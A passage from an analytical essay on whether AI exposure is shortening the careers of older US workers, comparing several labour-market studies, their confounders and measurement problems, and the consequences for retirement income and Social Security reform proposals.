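| Number of workers, quarterly analysis | -5.1%* | +3.0% | -2.9% |
| Unemployment rate, three-year change | 0.0 points | +0.3 points* | +0.2 points |
| Unemployment rate, quarterly analysis | -0.3 points | +0.1 points | +0.5 points* |
| Weekly hours, three-year change | +0.2 | +0.3* | 0.0 |
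| Weekly hours, quarterly analysis | +0.1 | 0.0 | -0.4* |

In the quarterly analysis, 50- to 64-year-olds were the only age group whose unemployment clearly rose with exposure. Those still in work also worked about 20 minutes less a week. This is the closest these studies come to a check on the Boston College result, and it points the same way. Sanzenbacher found a rise of 0.28 points in the share of employed people who are unemployed a year later. If slower hiring caused that rise, the unemployment rate would increase by about 0.35 points, using the job-loss and job-finding rates given earlier for the most exposed workers. The quarterly analysis's estimate of 0.5 points is close enough to that given its margin of error, although the two studies measure exposure differently.

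I would not count this as independent confirmation, though.

Both studies use the Current Population Survey, so both would be skewed if it happened to draw an unrepresentative sample of older workers. The three-year comparison finds that unemployment rose only 0.2 points among 50- to 64-year-olds, which could be chance, and slightly more among people aged 30 to 49. The evidence is stronger for college graduates, among whom the rise was about half a point in every age group. Graduates in their fifties and early sixties in exposed jobs thus seem to face somewhat more unemployment than before, even if their experience gives them some protection.

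### Is experience becoming more valuable?

If AI made experience scarcer and more useful, employers should be willing to pay more for it. Average hourly pay did rise by about 2 percent in the occupations whose exposure rose more, but Dominski and colleagues attribute this to changes in who works there. When they compare workers of the same age, education and other characteristics, the rise disappears. For 50- to 64-year-olds, the pay estimates are slightly negative but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

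The payroll data are mixed. Among new hires in exposed jobs, starting pay rose modestly faster for older people, as you would expect if employers wanted experience. But among people who stayed with the same firm, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have more direct evidence on whether AI helps experienced workers. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, separating those in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude. Among workers aged 50 and over, employment grew about 1.5 percent more in occupations where this complementary use was one standard deviation more common. Handing tasks over had no measurable link to employment in that age group, but it was linked to an 8 to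 10 percent drop in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds.

That supports the hopeful view. But in the same calculation, which uses data on Claude from March 2025, employment of people aged 50 and over grew 3.7 percent less in occupations where overall use of Claude was one standard deviation higher. This difference is more than twice the size of the gain from complementary use, and it is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With later data, the estimate is still negative but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The measures overlap a lot, so it is hard to say how much weight any one of them deserves. These estimates do not show that people over 50 do better in jobs where workers use AI most.

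AI could still lengthen careers in the long run. AARP reported a forecast of more exits soon and perhaps longer careers later, which makes sense if the two effects fall on different people. A 60-year-old who loses an accounting job in 2026 may never get another, while a 45-year-old accountant who has learned to work with AI could be in demand until she is 70. The gains among graduates aged 30 to 49 are consistent with this, and so is Friedberg's finding that computer users retired later, if computer use was the reason. But it will take at least a decade to find out whether today's 45-year-olds work longer than their predecessors.

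### Headcounts and exits

None of these studies found a clear fall in the number of older workers in exposed jobs, while Sanzenbacher found that more of them were leaving work. Both can be true because a headcount is a stock and exits are a flow. A stock is a quantity at one moment, like the water in a bath, and a flow is what runs in or out over a period. For workers aged 50 and over in an occupation:

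headcount next year = headcount now + arrivals − departures + people turning 50

Arrivals here include people who move in from other occupations. If more workers over 50 leave and employers replace each of them with someone else over 50, the headcount stays the same, but the people who left are still out of work.

Even if employers hire no extra workers, the effect on headcount is small. If an exposed occupation had 1,000 older workers, 120 might stop working each year and be replaced by 120 newcomers. Sanzenbacher estimated that one standard deviation more exposure raised the exit rate by half a percentage point, which would mean 125 departures in the first year. After three years, the headcount would be about 987. The loss is smaller than 15, or five extra departures a year, because some of those who left early would have left by then anyway.

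The gap between the most and least exposed occupations would be larger. In Dominski and colleagues' data, the top and bottom quarters of occupations are 2.6 standard deviations apart. If the top and bottom fifths in the payroll data were equally far apart, Sanzenbacher's estimate would imply about 13 extra exits a year per 1,000 workers and a headcount almost 4 percent lower by June 2026. The table compares these rough predictions with the measured changes. The range is two standard errors either side of the estimate.

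| Comparison | Predicted from exits | Measured | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 50 and over, payroll data, most against least exposed fifth | -4% | -0.9% | -6.7% to +4.9% |
| Ages 50–64, household survey, one standard deviation over three years | -1.3% | -0.8% | -4.6% to +2.9% |

Both predictions fall well inside the range, which also includes zero, so the headcount studies are too imprecise to detect a change as small as the one Sanzenbacher reported. The predictions are also probably too large, because they assume that nobody who stops working returns and that people aged 50 to 54, whom Sanzenbacher did not study, are affected as much as those over 55.

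The studies also differ in their upper age limits. The payroll data leave out everyone aged 70 and over, and Dominski and colleagues' oldest group ends at 64, while Sanzenbacher's sample has no upper limit. If much of the rise in exits came from people in their late sixties and seventies, the headcount studies would miss a good part of it.

### Where the studies still disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the share of workers who leave their firm each year, and their result appears to contradict Sanzenbacher. Since 2022, that share has fallen in every age group, in both the jobs most exposed to AI and those least exposed. If older workers were losing their jobs more often, you might expect it to rise.

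But leaving a firm is different from leaving work, because some people leave for a better job elsewhere. Suppose that out of 1,000 older workers, 70 used to change employers each year and 120 stopped working, so 190 left their firm. If 55 now change employers and 125 stop working, only 180 leave, even though more stop working. Something like this may have happened, since Ahn and Carollo found that exposed workers have been moving directly between employers less often.

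Hiring rates have also fallen at every age. When hiring and departures fall together, headcounts can hold steady, but anyone who loses a job has fewer openings to apply for. That would help explain why older workers can look safe in payroll data even though a household survey shows higher unemployment among them.

The payroll study's published rates don't settle whether employers are laying off more older workers, because they combine layoffs with resignations and retirements. A rise in layoffs could be hidden by a larger fall in the other two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves cite suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Ahn and Carollo's figures on permanent job losers aged 55 to 64 also suggest some increase. But the payroll data show no sign of layoffs large enough to shrink the older workforce.

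The claim that AI actively helps experienced workers is harder to reconcile with Sanzenbacher's findings than the claim that AI has hurt beginners most. If AI were already making people over 55 more valuable, they should be staying in exposed jobs longer, but Sanzenbacher found that slightly more of them are leaving. AI may be helping those who keep their jobs and harming those who lose them, with the harm outweighing the help so far. Or the rise in exits may have little to do with AI.

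## Whether AI or something else explains the rise in exits

Sanzenbacher calls the years before ChatGPT's launch a "pre-treatment period", which likens AI exposure to a drug in a trial. Researchers in a drug trial choose at random who gets the drug, so the two groups should otherwise fare alike. AI exposure was not assigned at random, and exposed workers are mostly well-paid office staff. Interest rates, office attendance and share prices also changed around the time ChatGPT appeared, and these changes may have affected exposed workers differently from others.

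### The assumption behind a causal reading

Suppose 90 of every 1,000 older workers in exposed jobs stopped working within a year before the launch, compared with 130 in other jobs. After the launch, the figures are 110 and 135. Exits rose by 20 in exposed jobs and by 5 in the others, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 40 to 25. Anyone who attributes that change of 15 to AI assumes the gap would otherwise have stayed at 40.

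Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. It can hold even if exposed jobs have lower exit rates to begin with and exits rise everywhere. It fails if something other than AI changes exits more in exposed jobs than in others. If higher interest rates alone would have cut the gap to 30, AI accounts for only 5 of the extra exits. If something else was widening the gap, AI accounts for more than 15.

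Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but researchers can check whether the gap between more and less exposed occupations was steady before AI arrived. In Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), three researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York explain that if AI had an effect, the two groups should move together until ChatGPT's release, and a lasting gap should open at some point afterward. They estimated the gap separately for each quarter, a method called an event study.

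The Boston College brief only compares the average before the launch with the average after it, so it has no such check. If exposed workers' advantage had been shrinking steadily since 2014, Sanzenbacher's regression would still show a rise in exits after the launch, because the average advantage would be smaller in the later years than in the earlier ones.

Year-by-year estimates would be rough. His estimate of half a percentage point, based on 28 months of interviews, has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, and one based on 12 months would have a margin of about 0.7. But estimates that drifted in the same direction for several years would still be a warning. He could also run the regression on his pre-pandemic data as if ChatGPT had launched in December 2016. If exits in exposed jobs seemed to rise after that date too, the real result would be much weaker evidence of an AI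 effect.

### The slump that began before ChatGPT

Employers were already advertising fewer jobs exposed to AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that US job ads for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years that March. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Together, these industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations, compared with less than 2 percent of those in the least exposed.

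Both are economists at Google, which would benefit if people worried less about AI and jobs. But the New York Fed researchers, using a different exposure measure, also found that ads for exposed jobs began to fall behind before ChatGPT's release. They saw no clear further break in the trend after the release, and the gap stabilized after 2023.

The evidence closest to Sanzenbacher's result comes from unemployment insurance records. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used these records to estimate the monthly risk of claiming unemployment benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk used to be 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed work. This gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. Sanzenbacher found a similar loss but has little data on when it began, because the study leaves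 out the interviews around ChatGPT's launch. New graduates often can't claim benefits, so these records are more relevant to established workers than most research on AI and jobs, although Frank and colleagues don't look separately at people over 55.

The Boston College study also tested whether interest rates could explain the rise in exits. In a regression that ignored rates, the risk of exit from exposed jobs showed a large and highly significant rise after ChatGPT's launch. The rise was no longer statistically significant when the regression let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's rate.

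Sanzenbacher's regression resembles the version that leaves out rates. It controls for the return on the Nasdaq, but the adjustment is the same for painters and programmers, so it cannot account for a downturn that hits programmers harder.

Frank and colleagues mention two other possible causes, both centered on technology companies. The first is that these companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and ads for software developers fell sharply after early 2022. The second, which they offer only as a hypothesis, is a tax rule that took effect in 2022. It required companies to spread deductions for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking them at once. Any of these causes would make Sanzenbacher's estimate of AI's effect too large.

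There are good reasons to doubt that interest rates explain everything. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, compared AI exposure with estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. The more exposed occupations were on average less sensitive to rates, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. The estimates come from Gregor Zens and his coauthors, whose research Iscenko and Curto Millet cite as evidence for the opposite view. Zens's team found that rate changes hit workers in easily automated jobs harder, but jobs that earlier technology could automate aren't necessarily the ones chatbots can help with.

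In Swedish data described in ProMarket, ads for jobs highly exposed to AI fell by about 12 percent relative to others after Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022. Any further fall after ChatGPT's release was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This timing points to interest rates, but an occupation's exposure to AI was unrelated to its sensitivity to rates. Higher rates may therefore not have caused the decline in exposed occupations, although it had clearly begun by the middle of 2022.

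*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper on workers aged 22 to 24, likewise finds that exposed industries are not unusually sensitive to unexpected rate changes. It attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative loss of employment to those changes. If the same share applied to older workers' exits, Sanzenbacher's half a point would fall to just under 0.4.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the gap among young workers kept widening through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations. Sanzenbacher could make the same exclusion for older workers, which would show how much his result depends on the technology slump.

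It would also help to know when in his "after" period the extra exits occurred. If AI is responsible, they should be rare in the earliest groups and more common later. An equally large effect from the start would fit the 2022 slump better. People first interviewed in December 2022 had their last interview in December 2023, only four months after OpenAI launched the business version of ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Census data showing that fewer than 6 percent of large businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in late 2023. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline among young workers becomes significant only in 2024.

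### Federal cuts and the AI boom

Sanzenbacher suggests that the Trump administration's cuts to government research and development may have hit exposed jobs especially hard. A statistician who loses her job when her university loses a federal grant has a high exposure score, as does an analyst who leaves a federal agency because of staff cuts, but AI caused neither exit. Such exits would exaggerate AI's effect. The regression controls for public-sector employment, but it treats the effect of working for the government on exits as the same in 2025 as in 2015.

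The cuts can explain only part of the "after" period. Fourteen of its 28 monthly groups had their last interviews by January 2025, before the administration could have cut anything. If the share of workers who depend on federal money were 5 percentage points higher in a job with a score of 72 than in one with a score of 54, and the cuts pushed a tenth of these workers out of work, the gap in exits would change by 0.5 points in the later 14 groups. The average change across all 28 would be 0.25 points, half of Sanzenbacher's estimate, but both assumptions are generous. He could largely answer this question by running the regression on the earlier 14 groups alone, though with half the data the estimate would be less precise.

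His other caveat is that AI start-ups are hiring data scientists and other people in exposed jobs, which may be keeping some older workers employed for now. More older workers could leave when that growth stops, or when AI takes over the jobs it helped create, so the effect could grow beyond half a point. The hiring doesn't bias the estimate of AI's effect so far, since it is also an effect of AI.

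### What the pandemic did to the comparison

The study left out follow-up interviews between March 2020 and December 2021, which removed the worst of the pandemic from the data. But 11 of the 73 monthly groups in the "before" period were first interviewed in 2021, when the job market was still far from normal. In Frank and colleagues' records, exposed workers' advantage grew during 2020 and 2021, probably because they could work from home. If exposed workers in these 11 groups had an unusually large advantage, the later loss would look bigger than it was.

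This can't account for most of the result. Even if the advantage in those groups were one percentage point larger than usual, which would make it nearly three times its normal size, the average over 73 groups would rise by only 0.15 points. Sanzenbacher could also drop the 2021 interviews and compare the years after the launch only with the years before the pandemic.

The effect of early retirements during COVID-19 is harder to judge. Someone who would have retired in 2023 but left in 2020 is missing from the later exits. If these people mostly came from shops, kitchens and other workplaces less exposed to AI, exits from those jobs would be unusually low after 2022, and exposed jobs would look worse by comparison. If they were mostly well-paid office workers who could afford to leave, their absence would instead hide some of AI's effect.

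### Working from home

Most jobs that AI can help with are also jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two, where 1 would mean that both measures rank occupations identically. They tested both as explanations for the falling share of beginners among new hires, using 243 million hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Each seemed to explain the fall on its own. With both in the same regression, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

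Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that the study has "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even less on AI use. His criticism of the remote work measures is a little harsh, because Lambert and Schindler got similar results when they repeated the test with employers whose ads offered remote or hybrid jobs.

Their finding suggests that studies like Sanzenbacher's, which measure AI exposure but not remote work, may mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI. But their explanation doesn't fit older workers. They argue that beginners are harder to train and supervise from a distance, so employers who allow remote work prefer experienced people, a preference that should have helped workers over 55.

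Remote work has probably kept some older people in exposed jobs for longer, hiding part of any increase in exits that AI caused. Of the 73 groups in the "before" period, 62 date from before the pandemic, when far fewer people worked from home. Even someone called back to the office three days a week is at home more than she was in 2017. Lambert and Schindler consider a return to the old arrangements unlikely, and they cite research linking remote work to higher labor force participation. Some exits could still have happened because employers took remote work away. A 62-year-old who has worked at home since 2020 may leave rather than go back to an hour's commute, and since her job probably has a high exposure score, her exit would make AI look more harmful than it is.

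### Rich enough to stop

Rising share and house prices could also have drawn people out of exposed jobs. Workers in these jobs are better paid, so more of them are likely to own shares and to have enough saved to retire when prices rise. That too would exaggerate the estimate of AI's effect. Sanzenbacher controls for earnings and for the Nasdaq's return, but not for the possibility that well-paid workers respond more strongly to a rising market.

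Greater wealth would lead more people to retire, but the clear increase was in unemployment. Wealth could still explain why some people left the labor force.

Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, goes further, saying that baby boomers with record stock market gains are leaving their jobs "in droves". He cites the participation rate for Americans aged 55 and over (the share who are working or looking for work), which fell 1.2 points in a year to 36.9 percent in July 2026, the lowest since March 2005. The same statistic appears in reports about people retiring to avoid AI, but it is poor evidence for either claim.

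### Why participation at 55 and over has fallen

Population aging alone could explain the fall in older people's labor force participation that Marketplace reported, from around 40 percent a decade ago to about 37 percent in spring 2026. In this invented example, the chance of being in the labor force stays the same at every age, but the overall rate falls because 60 of every 1,000 people are over 75 instead of under 65.

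| Age | In the labor force | People, earlier | Workers, earlier | People, later | Workers, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55–64 | 65% | 460 | 299 | 400 | 260 |
| 65–74 | 25% | 340 | 85 | 340 | 85 |
| 75 and over | 10% | 200 | 20 | 260 | 26 |
| All | | 1,000 | 404 | 1,000 | 371 |

"Workers" here includes people looking for work. The participation rate falls from 40.4 to 37.1 percent, even though people are retiring no earlier than they used to.

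Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that something similar has actually happened. The table gives the percentage of people aged 65 and over who were in the labor force.

| | 2015 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 65–69 | 27.9 | 28.4 | 28.9 |
| Women 70–74 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Women 75 and over | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Men 65–69 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Men 70–74 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
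| Men 75 and over | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

Women's participation rose in all three age groups over the decade. Men's rose at ages 65 to 69 and barely changed at older ages. The largest fall since 2022 in any of these groups was 0.6 percentage points, among men aged 65 to 69. The economist Jed Kolko, cited in Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* (2026), also concludes that participation among people 55 and over fell recently because boomers moved into the older part of that group, not because more people retired early.

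A statistical correction made the recent fall in participation look steeper. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusted the household survey to new population estimates with more people aged 65 and over. The Bureau first published a January participation rate of 37.9 percent for people 55 and over, according to FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026). By March, YCharts' *US Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026) showed 37.3 percent for January. The correction therefore seems to account for about half of the 1.2-point fall that Scheid reports.

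Alexander Bick's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) gives the participation rates and population shares needed to separate the causes. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the participation rate for people aged 55 and over fell by about 0.8 percentage points. A rise in the share of this group aged 65 and over, mostly due to the correction, lowered the rate by 0.6 points. Lower participation at ages 55 to 64 lowered it by another 0.3, and slightly higher participation at 65 and over raised it by 0.1. Most of the decline at ages 55 to 64 came in June alone, and Bick notes that this group's rate has moved as much in a single month before.

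None of this is evidence against Sanzenbacher's result. He compares people of the same age, so an aging population doesn't distort it. The increase he measured most clearly was in moves into unemployment, which wouldn't lower participation because unemployed people are still in the labor force.

### What an exposure score picks up

The 2022 slump, remote work and rising wealth all affect office workers more than painters, so researchers can't easily use an exposure score to separate these effects from AI's. Rai (2026) concludes in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that two widely used sets of ratings largely measure how much of a job is mental work. Those two sets make up about 64 percent of the index Sanzenbacher used. Frank and colleagues also found a moderate correlation (0.42) between exposure and pay.

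Sanzenbacher controls for pay and education, but he assumes that their effects on exits were the same before and after the launch. If the job market got worse for all graduates after 2022, his estimate of AI's effect would include part of that change, because graduates tend to have exposed jobs. This is a realistic concern, as the gap between the most and least exposed jobs in the payroll data on young workers halves when researchers account for education. Letting the effects of education and pay change after the launch would be an easy way to test the result for older workers.

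The scores also depend on which AI model assigns them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models rate the same tasks with the same instructions, taken from the ratings that carry the most weight in Sanzenbacher's index. The highest average exposure score from any model was 3.6 times the lowest, and the models agreed on as few as 57 percent of tasks. The choice of model changed the estimated effect of exposure on individual workers by a factor of up to 2.4. For counties, the estimated effect was negative and significant with one model's ratings but positive and insignificant with another's.

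Disagreement between models about the overall level of exposure matters fairly little here, because Sanzenbacher reports his main results per standard deviation. If one model gives accountants 80 and painters 10, and another gives them 40 and 5, the estimated effect of one point doubles, but the effect of a standard deviation stays the same. His conclusions could change, however, if the models ranked occupations differently, and a change of scale alone can't explain the reversal that Yin and colleagues found for counties.

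Other researchers have found more agreement about how jobs rank by exposure to AI. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), nine AI models rated anywhere from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent of British jobs as highly exposed, yet the rank correlations between their ratings were 0.74 to 0.92. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) also reports strongly correlated occupation scores from three newer models, using a different exposure measure.

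Averaging the nine British ratings raised their reliability from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96, where 1 means no random error. If scores have a reliability of 0.75 and their errors are purely random, a true effect of 0.67 points would appear as 0.5 points, so noisy scores could make the increase in exits look smaller than it is. But Yin and colleagues find that the errors aren't purely random, so they could also make it look larger.

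Sanzenbacher's index is less vulnerable than many to problems with AI-generated ratings, because GPT-4's ratings make up only about 23 percent of it. Still, he reports results for just one index. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin recommends showing the range of estimates from different measures. Repeating the regression with several indexes would show how much the result for older workers depends on the choice of index.

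### Do adoption data give the same answer?

The most readily available data on what workers actually do with AI come from AI companies' own users, who aren't typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that switching from one platform's data to another's changed the estimated effect on employment after ChatGPT's release by a factor of 1.9. Consumer and business data from the same company gave estimates with opposite signs. Some scores also mix usage with estimates of what AI could do, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) cautions that such a score cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption.

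Studies of AI adoption in workplaces also disagree. Ahn and Carollo found larger declines in job-finding in industries where adoption was high, but other problems in those industries could explain the declines. Frank and colleagues summarize several studies that found little or no effect. In Denmark, chatbot use became nearly universal in workplaces that supported it, with no measurable effect on earnings. In a US survey, AI use was associated with slightly higher wages and no decline in employment or job openings. But Frank and colleagues also cite a study in which companies that advertised for specialists in generative AI began to employ relatively fewer junior staff in 2023.

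These results make it less likely that AI has had a large effect on workers in general so far. They are weaker evidence about exits among workers 55 and over, because an extra five people per 1,000 leaving work each year would barely change average earnings or total employment. A direct test would compare accountants of the same age at companies that did and didn't adopt AI, and check whether exit rates already differed before adoption.

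Companies' own explanations can't replace such a test. Cappelli told Fortune that, from what he hears from employers, AI is "mainly an excuse for layoffs and not hiring". Employers want both anyway, he said, to get more out of their workers.

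## What shorter careers would mean for retirement income and Social Security

A 58-year-old who loses her job needs the same income whether the cause was AI, interest rates or a canceled federal grant. If she finds similar work within a few months, she can probably still retire when she planned to, but otherwise she may end up retired without having decided to.

### How a lost job becomes a retirement

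*Retiring Earlier Than Planned* (Munnell, Rutledge and Sanzenbacher, 2019) used interviews from 1992 to 2012 to follow 3,941 Americans who were working at about age 58. It compared the age when people planned to stop work with the age when they called themselves fully retired. Thirty-seven percent retired at least a year earlier than planned. More than half of those who meant to work until 66 or later stopped sooner.

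The researchers then estimated how much various unexpected events contributed to the 37 percent figure. For each event, the last column shows how that figure would have changed if nobody had experienced it.

| Event | Share of people | Chance of retiring early | Overall share if it never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost job, found no new one | 8.3% | +27.6 points | -2.3 points |
| Lost job, found a new one | 4.3% | -6.6 points | +0.3 points |
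| Changed jobs voluntarily | 8.1% | -6.8 points | +0.6 points |
| Spouse retired | 19.7% | +4.2 points | -0.8 points |
| Health got worse | 39.9% | +2.2 points per condition | -1.6 points |

People who lost a job and found another were less likely to retire early than similar people who had not lost one. About two-thirds of those who lost a job did not find another, and this was why job loss led to early retirement.

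The 27.6 points probably overstate the effect of a layoff, though. Someone who loses her job at 60, had planned to work until 65 and never works again will nearly always count as an early retiree, so the job loss and the early retirement are partly the same event. Some people who found no new job may also have been happy to stop working and never looked.

Health mattered more overall. If everyone had been healthy at 58 and stayed healthy, the share retiring early would have been 4.8 percentage points lower. All the events together explain only about a quarter of early retirements. Munnell and colleagues suggest the appeal of free time may account for some of the rest.

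More recent figures also show how much harder it is to return to work after 55. In January 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years. Of those aged 25 to 54, 74.5 percent were working again, compared with 55.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 34.4 percent of those 65 and over. More than half of the oldest group had left the labor force. Across all ages, the bureau found 66.1 percent back at work in January 2026 and described the rates for men and women as little different from two years earlier.

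### What it costs to stop at 62

Suppose Carol had kept her job at the furniture wholesaler until she was 62, then lost it and claimed Social Security straight away. She earned $1,410 a week, the average for the more exposed workers in Sanzenbacher's sample, and saved a tenth of it. She needs $4,000 a month to live on. At 67 her Social Security benefit would have been $2,500 a month. (The savings rate, the budget and the benefit are invented.)

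According to the Social Security Administration, people born in 1960 or later get their full benefit at 67, and claiming at 62 reduces a $1,000 monthly benefit to $700. The benefit shrinks by 5/9 of 1 percent for each of the first 36 months before full retirement age and by 5/12 of 1 percent for each additional month, according to AARP. Carol, who claims 60 months early, would lose 20 percent for the first 36 months and 10 percent for the other 24, or 30 percent in total. The cut is permanent, according to the Social Security Administration's *At what age should I start receiving my Social Security retirement benefits?*, so she would get $1,750 a month for life instead of $2,500, before adjustments for inflation.

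Stopping work and claiming benefits are separate decisions, so the table includes a version of Carol who stops working at 62 but lives on savings until 67. The table assumes she lives to 87 and leaves out taxes and investment returns.

| | Works and claims at 67 | Stops at 62, claims at 67 | Stops and claims at 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit | $2,500 | $2,500 | $1,750 |
| Needed from savings, age 62–67 | $0 | $240,000 | $135,000 |
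| Needed from savings, age 67–87 | $360,000 | $360,000 | $540,000 |
| Total needed from savings | $360,000 | $600,000 | $675,000 |

If Carol stops working and claims Social Security at 62, she uses $315,000 more of her savings than if she works to 67. She also misses five years of saving, worth about $37,000. Most of the loss comes from the missing paychecks. Claiming early accounts for only $75,000, and it would leave her better off if she died before about 78 and a half.

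But she needs $240,000 to live on while she waits until 67, or she has to take the reduced benefit. If she loses her job at 58, as in the original example, she needs another $192,000, or $4,000 a month for the four years before she can claim anything. Health insurance is extra until Medicare starts at 65.

Stopping work early may also harm her health. *Economists have found an answer to slowing cognitive decline* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a working paper by economists at the University of California, Irvine, who found that leaving employment led to cognitive decline among Americans aged 51 to 75. People may stop work because their memory is failing, so the economists looked at how cognitive scores changed after large local drops in the demand for labor, which one person's memory can't cause. But a slump can harm people in other ways, so the drop in scores may not be due entirely to lost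 work.

### The 2032 shortfall

The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, published on June 9, projects that Social Security's retirement fund will run out of reserves in 2032 and that its income will then cover 78 percent of benefits. Sanzenbacher gives the same date in his MarketWatch column and writes that benefits will fall by 22 percent unless Congress acts. If Carol is 58 in 2026, she will be 64 when the reserves run out. The cut would reduce her $1,750 benefit to $1,365.

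Some reports instead use 2034 and a 17 percent cut. Those figures assume that the retirement and disability funds are combined, which would require a change in the law.

The retirement fund paid out $1,449 billion in 2025 and took in $1,249 billion, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The trustees attribute this year's worse long-term outlook mainly to lower assumptions about births and immigration and to the 2025 tax law.

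Older workers who leave early because of AI have so far added very little to Social Security's shortfall. Carol and her employer would together have paid about $9,100 a year in Social Security tax. If 100,000 workers like her stopped paying, the program would lose about $0.9 billion a year. The projected shortfall for its two trust funds in 2026 is $204 billion.

Social Security's shortfall would affect these workers much more than their shorter careers would affect the shortfall. Sanzenbacher told CNBC that higher earners will probably see the larger benefit cuts in whatever Congress does next. "These are the very people who therefore need to work longer," he said.

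### Raising the retirement age for high earners

In the column, Sanzenbacher mentions a proposal to raise the retirement age for the top 40 percent of earners. He thinks this may have been good policy when these workers found it easier to keep working, but that AI may be eroding their advantage. He doesn't name the proposal, but his description fits a plan in *Fixing Social Security* (Primus, Watson and Smalligan, 2025), published through the Brookings Institution. Primus (2026) proposed it again in testimony in March.

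The proposal would affect the top 40 percent of earners, but the full retirement age would reach 70 only for the top 20 percent, according to a letter from the chief actuary's office at the Social Security Administration (2025). Workers would be ranked by their average earnings over their best 40 years. Those between the 61st and 79th percentiles would get part of the increase, and nobody below that would get any. The age would rise by two months a year from 2037 to 2054. The actuaries estimate this would save 0.55 percent of taxable payroll over 75 years, about an eighth of the deficit that the trustees now project.

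A higher full retirement age lowers the monthly benefit at whatever age someone claims. If Congress kept today's formula, a person with a full retirement age of 70 who claimed at 62 would be 96 months early and would get $550 of each $1,000 in full benefits, instead of today's $700. That 21 percent cut would be almost as large as the cut due in 2032, and it would be hardest on people who had lost their jobs and couldn't afford to wait.

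In Primus and Goldstein's *Conversation with Wendell Primus about how to fix Social Security*, Primus says the "simple reason" for the plan is that high earners live much longer. The gap in life expectancy between the top and bottom fifths of earners is 10.3 years for men and 6.4 for women. He adds that higher earners mostly "sit behind their desk" instead of doing hard physical labor. Sanzenbacher's finding weakens that second argument but doesn't affect the main one, which doesn't depend on how long people can work.

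Brookings' *Modifying the Social Security Blueprint in response to a deteriorating outlook* raises the possibility of increasing the retirement age to 72 or 73 for top earners, on the grounds that living longer "means an ability to work for more years." But someone healthy enough to work as an accountant at 71 may still be unable to find an employer who will hire her.

Sanzenbacher's result is also of limited use to Congress because the people who would face a full retirement age of 70 are now in their thirties or early forties, while everyone in his sample was at least 55. Whether high earners can work until 70 in the 2050s depends on how AI affects jobs over the next three decades, which is hard to predict from two or three years of data.

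Another part of the same plan would do more harm to people who lose their jobs early. Social Security currently bases benefits on a worker's best 35 years of earnings. The plan would raise that to 40, in steps, for people who turn 62 between 2032 and 2040. A woman who started work at 22 and lost her last job at 58 has 36 years of earnings. If she earned the same every year after adjusting for wage growth, four years of zeros would lower her average by 10 percent. Her benefit would fall by less than that, because the formula replaces a larger share of earnings when the average is low. The change would apply at every level of pay, and Brookings acknowledges that it is regressive. If AI does cut careers short, I would expect reformers to reconsider this provision first.

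The plan also includes an early benefit for people aged 58 and over who are too disabled to work but just miss the standard for disability insurance. Someone with a full retirement age of 67 who applies at 58 would get 85 percent of the full amount. A healthy accountant whose employer no longer needs her would not qualify.

ThinkAdvisor's *This Social Security Blueprint Would Raise Retirement Age for High Earners* (2025) reports that Social Security advocates find the plan's benefit cuts unacceptable. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the plan relies heavily on tax increases and would raise spending by about 12 percent, although the actuaries project lower spending than under current law from 2042 through 2075. Other proposals would raise the retirement age to 69. IBTimes UK's *Inside the Republican Plan To Raise the Retirement Age to 69* describes a bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders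 that would instead apply payroll taxes to income above $250,000, which doesn't depend on anyone working longer.

### How much does the AI effect change?
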